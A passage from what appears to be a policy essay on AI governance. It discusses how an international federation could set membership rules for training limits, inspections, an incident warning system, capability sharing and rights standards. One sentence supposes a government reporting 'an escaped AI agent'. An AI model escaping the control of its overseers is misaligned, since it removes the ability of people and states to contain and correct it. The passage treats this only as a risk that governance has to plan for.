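| Sharing of capabilities | Only states that keep the limits and admit inspectors | Members could turn shared chips and models to weapons or repression |
| Rights standards | States that protect those rights at home | Governments that violate the rights would weaken the text |

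Only the last task, where China's absence would do little damage, calls for something like a regime test. Excluding China would defeat the purpose of limits and inspection, so membership of the bodies responsible for them should depend on a state's conduct. A state that refused an agreed inspection, for example, could lose its vote until it complied.

The incident warning system should have the loosest membership requirements. A government that has just been caught cheating on a training limit may still have an escaped AI agent to report, and expelling it from the system would harm neighboring countries.

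Sharing capabilities is the hardest case. Most governments would join mainly for this, so the sharing has to be generous enough to attract them. But a government could also use a shared model that finds software flaws to break into a dissident's phone. Members could offer more dangerous capabilities only to states with a longer record of compliance and acceptable safeguards on their use. They could also offer access to a model through its developer's servers, which is easier to cut off than a copy of the weights.

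Dividing the tasks would let states pick the parts they like. China might accept warnings and shared technology while refusing inspection. The United States might do the same if its companies complained about foreign inspectors. The federation could prevent some of this by requiring states to accept the limits, the inspections and the shared technology together or not at all, while keeping warnings open to everyone. Adding the rights standards to that package would please many voters in democracies, but it would give China a reason to refuse the inspections, which matter to those voters' safety.
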